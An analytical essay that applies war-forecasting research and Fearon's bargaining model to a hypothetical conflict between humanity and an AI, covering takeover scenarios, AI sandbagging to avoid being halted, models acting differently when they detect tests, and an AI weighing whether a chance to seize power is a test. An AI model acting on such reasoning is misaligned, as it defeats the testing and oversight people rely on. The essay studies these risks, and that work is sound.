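SepaRank can keep ranking models past the point where people could write the questions, but it doesn't measure how far the models are from humans. Its scores compare each model with the others in the game, so they always average zero. If every model improved but their results against one another stayed the same, no score would change. Removing the weakest model would change the others' scores without any change in their abilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index at least keeps its scale fixed when new models arrive.

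The protocol is also poor at showing how far ahead a single leader is. Suppose only one of the five solvers can answer a question and is certain of the answer, while the other four answer 50%. The proposer earns 0.16, about a quarter of what it got for dividing the solvers three to two. Models therefore have little reason to ask questions that would reveal one exceptional opponent, and choosing strong solvers more often helps only if there are several strong solvers.

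Adding people to the game would place them on the same scale as the AIs, but only as long as they could understand some of the questions. People who understand none of them can do no better than answer 50% every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 whether the AIs are slightly or vastly more capable than they are.

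## How well measures of national power have predicted the winners of wars

Wars between states have no maximum score and no referee to disallow a move. They are also the largest set of such contests in which people have tried to measure the capability gap between opponents beforehand. Political scientists usually rely on data from the Correlates of War project, which cover states and their conflicts from 1816 onward.

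### The capability ratio

The project's Composite Indicator of National Capability (CINC) gives each state the average of its shares of six world totals: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, population and urban population. A state with 8% of the world's population, 6% of its urban population, 4% of its military personnel, 3% of its energy consumption, 2% of its military spending and 1% of its iron and steel production has a score of 0.04. Against a state that scores 0.01, its capability ratio is 4 to 1, or 0.8 as a share of the two states' combined score.

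Despite its name, the index counts a state's resources, not what the state can do with them. *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter, calls it a proxy for power and contrasts it with the international relations scholar Hans Morgenthau's list of nine components of national power. That list includes morale, the quality of diplomacy and the quality of government, none of which are in the index.

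The equal weights are also arbitrary. Suppose state X has large shares of the world's people and soldiers but little industry, while state Y has the reverse, and both average 8%. The ratio treats them as equal, although most generals would prefer one army to the other. In the actual data, China's average passed that of the United States in the mid-1990s, when American forces were far ahead in almost every kind of modern weapon.

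### A better forecast from the same data

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the ratio predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes, which range from threats of force to full wars. It did barely better than random guessing. They then trained machine-learning models on the same underlying data, treating each of the six components as a separate predictor and estimating from past disputes how much each one mattered. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score estimates the probability that one state would beat another if they fought. It predicted outcomes an order of magnitude better than the ratio.

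A forecast that is ten times better than one "barely better than guessing" can still leave a lot of uncertainty. In a hypothetical example using the base-2 logarithmic score, a forecaster who always gives each side a 50% chance loses 1 point per contest. One who always gives the eventual winner a 51% chance loses 0.97, an improvement of about 0.03. Ten times that improvement would bring the loss down to 0.71, the same as always giving the eventual winner a 61% chance.

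Most militarized disputes also end without a clear winner, often because neither side pushes very far. The ratio could do badly on these disputes because it doesn't predict which ones will produce a winner, so its failure doesn't show that it would be equally bad at predicting who wins wars fought to a finish.

Still, the choice of measure matters. Carroll and Kenkel repeated 18 earlier studies of pairs of states, and in most of them replacing the standard measure with DOE scores improved the fit, including on data not used to fit the models. When they used DOE scores to repeat another study, by Reed and colleagues, they reached a different conclusion from the original. They found that conflict was always most likely when the state that benefited less from the existing arrangement was much stronger than the other.

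This seems to conflict with a remark in *The Balance of Power and War* that all the common measures of power are strongly correlated, so swapping one for another rarely changes much. Both can be true, because any sensible measure puts the United States far above Fiji, and pairs like that make the measures agree. States that quarrel seriously are often closer in strength, and the details of a measure matter more for them.

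### Gross and net resources

Michael Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), argues that the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) fails because it counts gross resources. A large population produces a great deal, but it also has to be fed, policed and defended, and only what remains is available for competing with other states. He would therefore subtract production, welfare and security costs. Because complete records of these costs don't exist for the past two centuries, he uses GDP multiplied by GDP per person as a rough substitute, and finds that it predicts the winners of disputes and wars more often than GDP or CINC does.

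The textbook chapter describes a related measure called surplus domestic product, which is GDP minus the minimum spending needed to keep the population alive. Suppose this minimum is $700 a person and two states have the following economies.

| | State A | State B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 million | 20 million | 0.2 to 1 |
| Income per person | $1,000 | $4,000 | 4 to 1 |
| GDP | $100 billion | $80 billion | 0.8 to 1 |
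| GDP × income per person (index, A = 100) | 100 | 320 | 3.2 to 1 |
| GDP minus subsistence | $30 billion | $66 billion | 2.2 to 1 |

A is ahead on GDP but well behind on both net measures, by a ratio of 3.2 on one and 2.2 on the other. We can't use either ratio to predict who would win a war until someone has compared such ratios with the outcomes of actual wars.

Mark Souva's *Material Military Power* (2023) drops CINC's population and steel components and builds a yearly measure for 1865 to 2019, mainly from states' weapons. Souva reports that it predicts the outcomes of wars and disputes better than CINC. This is expected, since tanks and warships affect fighting more directly than steel production does. But weapon stocks are also easier to change than industrial capacity. In 1939 the United States had a small army and enormous industry, so a count of its weapons would have been a poor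 guide to its military strength in 1944.

### Rating states by their results

One could ignore resources and infer strength from who beat whom, as Elo ratings do for chess players. *Modeling “Effectiveness” in International Relations* proposes doing this for states with the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as Elo's formula. The model estimates each state's hidden ability from the outcomes of conflicts. The paper uses it to examine whether democracies are better at winning and whether the side that starts a conflict has an advantage.

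States are hard to rate the way Elo rated chess players because they have fought too few wars. There have been roughly a hundred wars between states since 1816, while 200 states form 19,900 possible pairs. Few states have fought the thirty wars that Elo would have wanted before trusting a rating, and their strength changes between wars. For example, Japan beat Russia in 1905, but the Soviet army overran Japanese forces in Manchuria in 1945.

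Beckley's more basic objection to judging power by outcomes is that we have to wait for them. An outcome also shows who won but not how much of the result was due to power, since we can't observe what the loser would have done otherwise. To forecast a conflict, we have to rely on resources or on the outcomes of other conflicts.

### How the two sides fight

A count of resources leaves out, among other things, how armies fight. Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) argues that since the First World War the results of battles have depended heavily on whether armies use what he calls the modern system: cover, concealment, dispersion, small units that can manoeuvre independently, and close cooperation between infantry, tanks and artillery. Mastering these methods lets an army survive against much greater firepower that would otherwise cause it terrible losses.

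Stephen Biddle's example of an extreme result is the 1991 Gulf War. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), he notes that a coalition of 795,000 troops destroyed an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands and lost only about 240 killed, or one in 3,300. He argues that neither better technology nor better training alone explains so low a figure. American tank crews could see through dust and darkness, but the Iraqis had also given away their tanks' positions by piling sand around them, and had posted too few lookouts. In simulations of one battle, removing either the technology or the Iraqi mistakes raised American losses considerably.

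If Biddle is right, the coalition's advantage depended partly on Iraq. The same army with the same equipment would have had a smaller advantage over an opponent that hid better. No measure of the coalition alone would correctly forecast its results against both opponents, which is a milder form of the problem that rock-paper-scissors causes for Elo ratings.

Ivan Arreguín-Toft found that strategy affects who wins wars between very unequal sides. His *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) covers conflicts from 1800 to 1998 in which one side had at least ten times the material power of the other. The stronger side won 71% of them, but its win rate fell from 88% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 45% after 1950. He distinguishes direct strategies, which aim to destroy the enemy's armed forces, from indirect ones such as guerrilla warfare, which aim to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The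 stronger side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same kind of strategy, but only 37% when they used opposite kinds.

These figures are the best-known evidence that a large lead in power doesn't guarantee victory, but the leads were smaller than they sound. Arreguín-Toft measures material power by multiplying population by armed forces, so a side with 3.2 times the people and 3.2 times the soldiers counts as ten times as powerful. A threefold lead in both is substantial, but much smaller than Stockfish's advantage over a person.

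When the weaker side won, it was usually by outlasting a stronger side that gave up and went home, as the United States did in Vietnam. North Vietnam never threatened to conquer the United States. Such wins against distant opponents with limited aims are weaker evidence about wars in which the stronger side has nowhere to withdraw to, or wants what the weaker side needs to live.

### The wars that did not happen

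All of this evidence comes from disputes that turned violent, which are not a random sample of all disputes. Gartzke (1999) explains why in *War Is in the Error Term*, whose title refers to the part of the data that a statistical model leaves unexplained. War is costly, he argues, so two states that agreed on how a war would end would both do better to settle on those terms at once. The settlement would reflect whatever both sides know about their relative power, so only what they don't know can make them fight.

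He compares this with a poker game in which every player always holds the same cards. The players would soon learn who had which hand, and those sure to lose would stop betting. The strong hands would still be strong, but the record of bets would contain few of the most lopsided match-ups.

Gartzke concludes from the argument that researchers can do well at finding the pairs of states that won't fight and at anticipating crises, but will do little better than guessing at which crises will become wars. He doesn't address who wins, so extending the argument to winners is a further step. A made-up example shows how large the effect on predicting winners could be.

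Suppose 1,000 disputes arise. In 900 of them the stronger side would win a war 99% of the time, and in the other 100 it would win 55% of the time. If every dispute led to war, a measure of power that always identified the stronger side would predict the winner about 95% of the time. Now suppose the weaker side gives way in nearly all the lopsided disputes, so that war follows in only nine of them and in 50 of the close ones. The measure would then predict the winner in only about 62% of those 59 wars, even though it identified the stronger side as accurately as before.

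The few lopsided wars are probably unusual, because a weak state that refuses to yield may have a strength nobody has counted, such as terrain, allies or a willingness to suffer. In 1939 and 1940 the Soviet Union made demands on Finland and the three Baltic states. The Baltic states let Soviet troops in without a fight and lost their independence. Finland, with fewer than 4 million people against about 170 million, fought in winter forests and gave up roughly a tenth of its territory but remained independent. A list of wars includes Finland's case but omits the three in which the stronger side got everything it wanted.

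There is some direct evidence that unequal states fight less. *The Balance of Power and War* analyses confrontations between 1816 and 2014 and finds that more unequal pairs of states fight less often. A separate analysis in the paper, of which state starts a confrontation, finds that a state is more likely to do so the stronger it is relative to the other. The paper estimates that a tenfold lead raises the odds of starting one by about 21%, but the probability is so small that this changes it very little.

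The two findings are compatible, although the chapter treats them as contradictory and leaves the difference unexplained. Suppose evenly matched pairs of states have 20 confrontations, with each side starting ten, and the same number of unequal pairs have 16, with the stronger side starting 11 and the weaker side five. The unequal pairs then have fewer confrontations, even though a state starts more of them the stronger it is relative to the other. However, the support for selection is weak, because the effects are small and the chapter calls the results brittle. According to *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), scholars still don't agree on whether equality or a large imbalance is more likely to trigger disputes.

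Measures of national power have left out the loss-of-strength gradient, the tendency of a state's power to fall with distance from home. A state that is ten times as strong as its opponent at the start, but loses 20% of its remaining strength with every 1,000 kilometres, is about level with an opponent fighting at home 10,000 kilometres away. Some wars that look lopsided by these measures may therefore have been close where the fighting took place.

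Gartzke's argument assumes that states are rational and that their beliefs are right on average. Leaders who habitually overrate their own armies would start wars that a better-informed outsider could forecast. So selection explains some of the poor record of power measures, but we can't tell from the argument how much.

### When the gap was enormous

Evaluating the claim about superhuman AI would take a fair sample of extremely unequal contests. Nobody has one, for the reason just given, but some cases are known. In 1896 the Royal Navy won a war against Zanzibar in about 40 minutes by bombarding the sultan's palace. When Germany invaded Denmark in 1940, the Danish government surrendered the same morning. At Omdurman in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army of about 25,000 with machine guns and modern artillery fought roughly twice as many Sudanese and killed more than 10,000 of them, while losing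 about 50 men. Any competent observer who knew the weapons on both sides could have predicted these results.

Upsets happen even at disparities of this kind. In January 1879 a Zulu army armed mostly with spears destroyed a British force of about 1,800 at Isandlwana. The Zulus surprised the British, who had carelessly split their army and failed to fortify their camp. But Britain had the resources to try again. It sent reinforcements and had conquered the kingdom by that summer.

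These cases suggest that forecasts become more reliable as the gap grows, as in chess. But a few famous victories can't establish whether the stronger side wins 95% or 99.9% of wars with a large gap. The cases also show that the gap in weapons mattered more than the number of soldiers, which CINC counts at full weight.

### An opponent that no model has seen

Some of these findings also apply to a conflict with an AI. Adding up resources with equal weights predicts winners poorly, and learning the weights from past results works better. How a side fights can outweigh a moderate advantage. The weak performance of power measures in recorded wars is no reason to think that a very large gap would fail to predict the winner, because quarrels with the largest gaps are the most likely to be missing from the record.

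Models trained on disputes between states can't be relied on to predict the outcome of a conflict between people and an AI. Carroll and Kenkel could learn how much soldiers and steel matter because states had already fought many disputes. There has been no conflict between people and an AI from which to learn how much computing power, coding skill or persuasion matters. A model trained on states could still produce a probability if someone entered numbers for an AI, but that probability would be untested.

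Such a calculation could go badly wrong with CINC. An AI has no population, urban population or soldiers. If it also had no factories or military budget, but controlled data centres that used 1% of the world's energy, its score would be one sixth of 1%, and the rest of the world would lead it by about 600 to 1. The score correctly reflects a point Lee stresses, that an AI might start with very little. But it doesn't measure what the AI could do with its 1%, or how much of the other 99% it could take over by hacking the systems that control that energy or persuading its owners.

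The closest historical precedent for an AI with few resources but superior ability may be the small European forces that conquered much larger populations. But those forces had the backing of states at home, and in Mexico and Peru they also had local allies and epidemics that killed much of the opposing population. An AI would have no home country and, at first, no territory. The loss-of-strength gradient would also apply differently to an AI, since it could copy itself to another continent in minutes, but every computer it ran on would be in a building that people could reach.

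## What either side could know before a conflict

People and an AI would have no earlier conflict with each other to learn from, so each side would have to judge its chances from what it knew about itself and its opponent. These judgements would help decide whether the two sides fought, even if they were badly wrong.

### Why there is usually a better option than war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon worked out the argument that Gartzke later relied on. Even the winner would avoid the losses of fighting by settling beforehand, so it is odd that leaders ever go to war.

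In his model, two sides dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize and each side bears a cost. Suppose humanity and an AI both know that the AI would win with probability 0.7, and fighting would cost each of them 0.1. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the AI and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to humanity. These are the smallest shares each side should accept, and they add up to 0.8. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8 is at least as good for both sides as a war. Fearon calls this set of deals the bargaining range, and its width is the sum of the two costs.

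A bargaining range exists however unequal the two sides are, because a stronger side can get a larger share without fighting for it. The trouble starts when the two sides disagree about the odds. If the AI puts its own chance of winning at *a*, humanity puts its own chance at *h*, and their costs are *c*ₐ and *c*ₕ, a deal is possible only if

(*a* − *c*ₐ) + (*h* − *c*ₕ) ≤ 1

Rearranging gives *a* + *h* ≤ 1 + *c*ₐ + *c*ₕ, so no settlement exists when the two estimates add up to more than 1 plus both costs.

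| AI's estimate of its chance | Humanity's estimate of its chance | Cost to each | Smallest shares they accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.9 |

In the second row, the two sides together want 1.1 and there is only 1 to share, so they can't agree. In the third row they are just as optimistic, but both would lose enough by fighting that they can still settle.

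The model measures what each side loses by fighting as a fraction of what is at stake. If control of the whole future were at stake, even a terrible war might destroy only a small fraction of its value. If that fraction were 0.01 for each side, and their estimates of their own chances of winning added up to 1.03, that would be enough to rule out a deal.

### Why the two sides can't just compare notes

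If an AI has a 0.7 chance of winning, people can't have a 0.6 chance, so at least one side in that example is wrong. If both were rational, each would infer from the disagreement that the other might know something it didn't. Fearon relies here on the economist John Harsanyi's argument that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. So rational sides can disagree about the odds only if at least one has private information. We still need to explain why they don't share it, since sharing it would reveal a deal that both prefer to war.

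One reason is that it is easy to claim strength, and a weak AI has as much incentive as a strong one to say that it would win. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect because the Germans knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate. Their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

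A side can also lose its advantage by proving that it has one. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chance at 50% if it attacked immediately, so the two estimates added up to nearly 150%. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew much better than Russia did how good its own army had become. Most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise, but explaining its plan would have helped the Russians to defeat it.

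An AI could be in the same position. If its main advantage were an unknown flaw in the software that runs a power grid, demonstrating the flaw would let engineers repair it, and the AI would lose that advantage.

A neutral mediator would not solve this problem. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explain in their survey *Causes of War* that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when a side has private information about the balance of power. Suppose an AI knows whether it is strong, with a 0.9 chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 0.3 chance. People think the two are equally likely, and fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 0.1 of what is at stake. A strong AI can expect 0.8 from fighting, so it won't accept less. Offering 0.8 to any AI would leave people with 0.2, less than the 0.3 they can expect from fighting, so they will offer it only to an AI they believe is strong.

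A weak AI would then claim to be strong, since people who knew the truth would give it at most 0.4. The only way to keep it honest is to make the claim risky. If two thirds of such claims led to war, a weak AI could expect 0.8 × ⅓ + 0.2 × ⅔ = 0.4 from lying, no more than from telling the truth. A strong AI would accept this risk because fighting is also worth 0.8 to it. So peace can't be guaranteed, even though both sides are rational and could sign a binding treaty.

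Peace is much easier to keep if each side's private information is only about how much it minds fighting. Both sides then know the odds of winning, so a mediator can propose dividing the prize in proportion to those odds, and each side will prefer its share to a war. Knowing the size of the capability gap would therefore help both sides keep the peace, as well as predict the winner.

Gartzke adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, because a side that is unsure about its opponent may still happen to make an offer the opponent accepts.

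### Goldstein's argument about AI

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Simon Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's model to AI and concludes that the two sides would be unusually likely to disagree about their odds of winning. He gives many reasons why an AI's strength is hard to judge. Benchmarks measure its ability imprecisely, and nobody knows how to convert a percentage of correct answers into a chance of victory. People understand little about how AI systems make decisions, and the systems can behave unpredictably in situations unlike those they were trained on. The fighting might be mostly digital, at speeds no army has experienced, and familiar weapons might not work, since a biological weapon, for example, would not damage a data centre.

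Goldstein sees that this isn't enough for his conclusion. If the odds are equally hard for both sides to judge, they could both settle on 50% and make a deal. So he adds three reasons to expect disagreement. AIs and people may analyse the same evidence differently. Either side may bluff, and a bluff works better when the truth is hard to check. And people are likely to be overconfident, because many of them doubt that AI could be a real opponent. Someone who puts humanity's chance of winning at 1 and the cost of war at 0.1 will demand at least 0.9. If the AI's cost is also 0.1, no deal is possible once the AI puts its own chance above 0.2.

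The point about analysing evidence differently does not fit easily with Goldstein's assumption that both sides are broadly rational. In Fearon's account, if two sides have the same evidence and reach different conclusions, at least one of them is reasoning imperfectly. The disagreement is still just as likely, but this suggests a different remedy, which is for people to adopt the AI's estimate of the odds if it were clearly better at weighing evidence. However, they couldn't trust it to report that estimate honestly.

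Goldstein's suggestions include better tests of abilities that matter in war, more research into how AI systems work internally, war games that involve AI, and AIs designed to analyse data more as people do.

Even if both sides knew the present gap exactly, they might still fight, because the gap might grow. Suppose they agree that the AI would win a war this year with probability 0.3 and a later one with probability 0.9. The prize is worth 1 over all time, with this year accounting for 0.05 of that, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. If they wait, a later war will not be worth fighting, so the AI can demand everything and they will end up with at most 0.05. The AI would promise them more to prevent an attack now, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was strong.

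Goldstein thinks AI would create this problem because its abilities can grow quickly and in jumps. He also points out that the most obvious concessions would change the balance of power. An AI that agreed to an off-switch, or gave up the right to improve itself, would be weaker in the next round of bargaining.

### An AI with no reason to bargain

Goldstein restricts his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. He says that models like Fearon's don't apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less in a conflict as the difference in power grows. Many people who fear superintelligence expect a gap that large, and they can object that such an AI would simply take what it wanted.

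Fearon's formula still applies to a vastly superior AI, but it leaves people only a small share. If the AI would win with a probability of 0.999 and would lose the equivalent of 0.001 of the prize by fighting, it should accept no less than 0.998 of the prize, so people could keep at most 0.002. Whether they could live on that depends on what the prize is. If it were the Earth's land, they would have an area about the size of Italy, while 0.2% of the whole solar system would be far more than people use now.

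*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) studies when a bargain would leave people at least as well off as they were before AI. In the model, an AI that doesn't care about people will agree to such a bargain only if people's leverage is greater than the share of resources they need. Leverage consists of the fraction of the AI's output that depends on human help and the fraction that people could destroy if bargaining failed.

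Suppose people need a tenth of all resources, and the AI no longer depends on their help. If it produces 100 units and people could destroy 20, their leverage is 0.2 and a good deal is possible. If its output grows to 1,000 and people can do no more damage than before, their leverage falls to 0.02, and the AI will not accept any deal that keeps them as well off, even though they can still destroy 20 units.

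Mohseni assumes without proof that human leverage shrinks as AI becomes more capable. The model also allows for an AI that can get everything it wants without taking anything from people, in which case people lose nothing when bargaining fails. So a vast capability gap removes the AI's reason to bargain, but the AI has a reason to attack only if it also wants something that people have.

The objection does limit what Goldstein's argument can show. He calls the range of roughly human-level power a wide middle, but an AI that improved quickly might pass through it in months. Disagreement about the odds also affects the outcome less when the gap is huge. If the AI correctly puts its chance of winning at 0.999 and people put their own at 0.5, people will refuse any deal the AI would offer and then almost certainly lose. They would still need to know how large the gap was to decide whether to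 accept a bad settlement.

### What tests of an AI can miss

People learn what an AI can do mainly by testing it, and the tests work only if the AI tries. An AI could instead sandbag, meaning deliberately perform below its ability. Mohseni argues that a rule of halting any AI that seems too capable would encourage sandbagging. Under that rule, a highly capable AI does better by hiding its ability whenever it gives up less by hiding than it expects to gain. For example, if continuing to operate is worth 10 to the AI and testers would catch it 30% of the time, it expects to gain 7 by hiding, so it hides if it gives up less than 7 to do so.

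This also applies to well-intentioned AIs if they value continuing to operate, so hiding would not be evidence of bad intentions. If such AIs are not too common, the tests are uninformative in the cases where people need the information. Mohseni recommends that the decision to halt an AI not depend on its capability alone.

According to *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), researchers have shown that leading models can do badly on selected subjects when instructed to, and some models have underperformed strategically without being told to. The paper borrows a method that psychologists use to catch people who fake memory loss. Someone who knows nothing should get about 50 of 100 two-choice questions right by guessing, and has about one chance in 25,000 of getting 30 or fewer. Anyone who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. But the small models in the study did not avoid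 the right answers when told to underperform, so the method would have missed them.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes an experiment in which one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to work out which ones did. The second team could not reliably tell the underperforming models from the honest ones.

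The testers had more success drawing out the hidden ability. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding something. That hardly matters for estimating the capability gap, because we want to know the best a system can do, regardless of why it fell short. The bigger limitation is that the method needs a correct demonstration, which nobody could supply for abilities beyond the human range.

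An AI may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, reported that models often noted in their reasoning that they were being tested, and were less likely to take covert actions when they did. The experiments were about honesty rather than ability, but tests of ability face a similar difficulty, because people want to know what a model would do when it doesn't think it is being tested.

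Under-elicitation, in which testers fail to bring out a system's best performance, is a more ordinary and probably more common problem. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests of how well models find and exploit security weaknesses. To keep results comparable over time, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task and gives it only simple supporting software. AISI acknowledges that these limits understate what the models can do. Without the token limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them.

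In a separate exercise, AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on simulated attacks against small company networks, and found that the models would probably have done better with more. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview also did better than the one AISI first tested. It completed a network attack called "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, which no model had managed before. An opponent that judged Mythos Preview by the earlier results would have underestimated it, even without any deception by the AI.

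Errors of this kind can also make AI look stronger than it is. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI says its results don't show how these abilities would work against defended systems.

### How far estimates of progress have missed

Since a growing gap can cause a war by itself, people would also need to know how capable AI will be later. AISI wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. In November 2025, it also estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded this faster trend.

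The revision is large, since an ability that doubles every 8 months grows eightfold in two years, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 34-fold. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the research firm Lyptus Research estimated a doubling time between these two, at 5.7 months since 2024.

AISI's figures describe past progress, and AISI warns that its curve isn't a prediction. But anyone planning a defence has to assume some rate of progress, and a planner who had used the November figure would have been wrong within months. AISI also tested its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check shows how solid the past trend is, but nobody could have used it to predict that the next two models would depart from that trend.

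Experts have also expected specific achievements later than they happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the median domain expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute's later projection of when AI would match superforecasters was also too late, but only by about four months.

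Forecasts have often overestimated what AI would soon do in the physical world. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have a million self-driving taxis on the road the following year. A conflict would probably involve physical tasks too, so it isn't safe to assume people will always underestimate AI.

### What an AI knows about its own ability

An AI might also misjudge what it could do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before they tried. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most tended to give somewhat higher probabilities to the tasks they went on to solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling easier tasks from harder ones, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve from one version to the next.

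In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned a dollar if it solved the task and lost a dollar if it failed, and the researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted only the tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract, while one that accepted everything would earn nothing. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour after failing and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 made a profit by becoming more cautious and accepting only about half the contracts. It got no better at predicting which tasks it could solve.

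The models' choices were close to rational given their beliefs, but those beliefs were too optimistic. In Fearon's model, this combination prevents a settlement.

More experience with a task didn't always help either. On longer programming jobs, the researchers asked for a new estimate after every step, and the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found a larger error in models that judged their work after finishing it. In the worst case, Google's Gemini estimated a 77% success rate when the true rate was 22%.

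*Blind Spots* (2026) asked newer models to predict their success on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. All of them were overconfident. On the harder of two sets of tasks, predicted success exceeded actual success by 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best-calibrated model, and by 41 points for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. The models lowered their predictions for the harder set, but by less than their success fell.

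Errors of this size could matter in a conflict. Suppose the AI's true chance of winning is 0.55 and humanity's is 0.45. If each side overrates its chance by 15 percentage points, their estimates are 0.7 and 0.6, and with costs of 0.1 they can't settle.

A much more capable AI might not make such errors. Barkan and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and they warn that calibration could improve quickly. People aren't obviously better, since earlier studies found that language models predicted their own results on trivia questions about as accurately as people did, or more accurately. But a model can learn to predict its success at programming because it can try thousands of tasks and see the results. It could not practise a war against humanity this way, so even an AI that predicts its own performance very well in other areas might have little idea of its chances of winning.

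Overconfidence would make war more likely, but it could also lead an AI to act too early, while people could still stop it. Barkan and colleagues make this point about cyberattacks, where a failed attempt can alert the victim. They see current models' poor self-knowledge as one limit on how dangerous the models are.

### What an AI could know about humanity

The AI would need to judge humanity's strength as well as its own, and humanity's would in some ways be easier to judge than an AI's. People have written a great deal about their armies, economies and past wars, and an AI could read far more of it than any general could. Human abilities also change little in a few months, whereas a model that AISI tested in the spring might have a far more capable successor by autumn.

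Much of what would matter in a conflict is secret or unknown. Governments hide their best weapons and plans, and nobody knows how several billion people would respond to an attack by a machine, because it has never happened. They might unite or blame one another. People often misjudge how others will respond even to a human attack. In February 2022, many Western analysts expected Kyiv to fall within days of a Russian invasion. They had good information about both armies but underestimated how well the Ukrainians would fight and how badly the Russians had planned.

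A hostile AI might be better than people at predicting what the AI systems on humanity's side would do, but it would still have to guess whether the owners of those systems could keep control of them.

An AI also can't be sure that an apparent chance to seize power is real, because testers build artificial situations to see what models do. If it thought it had a 90% chance of succeeding if the situation was real, but a 30% chance of being in a test, its estimate of success would fall to 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. An AI could therefore know its own strength precisely and still hold back.

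Secrecy protects people in a similar way. A hidden method of shutting down data centres would help them win a war, but it couldn't persuade the AI to settle, because the AI wouldn't include it in its estimate. If they revealed the method, the AI might become more willing to make a deal, or it might find a way around the method.
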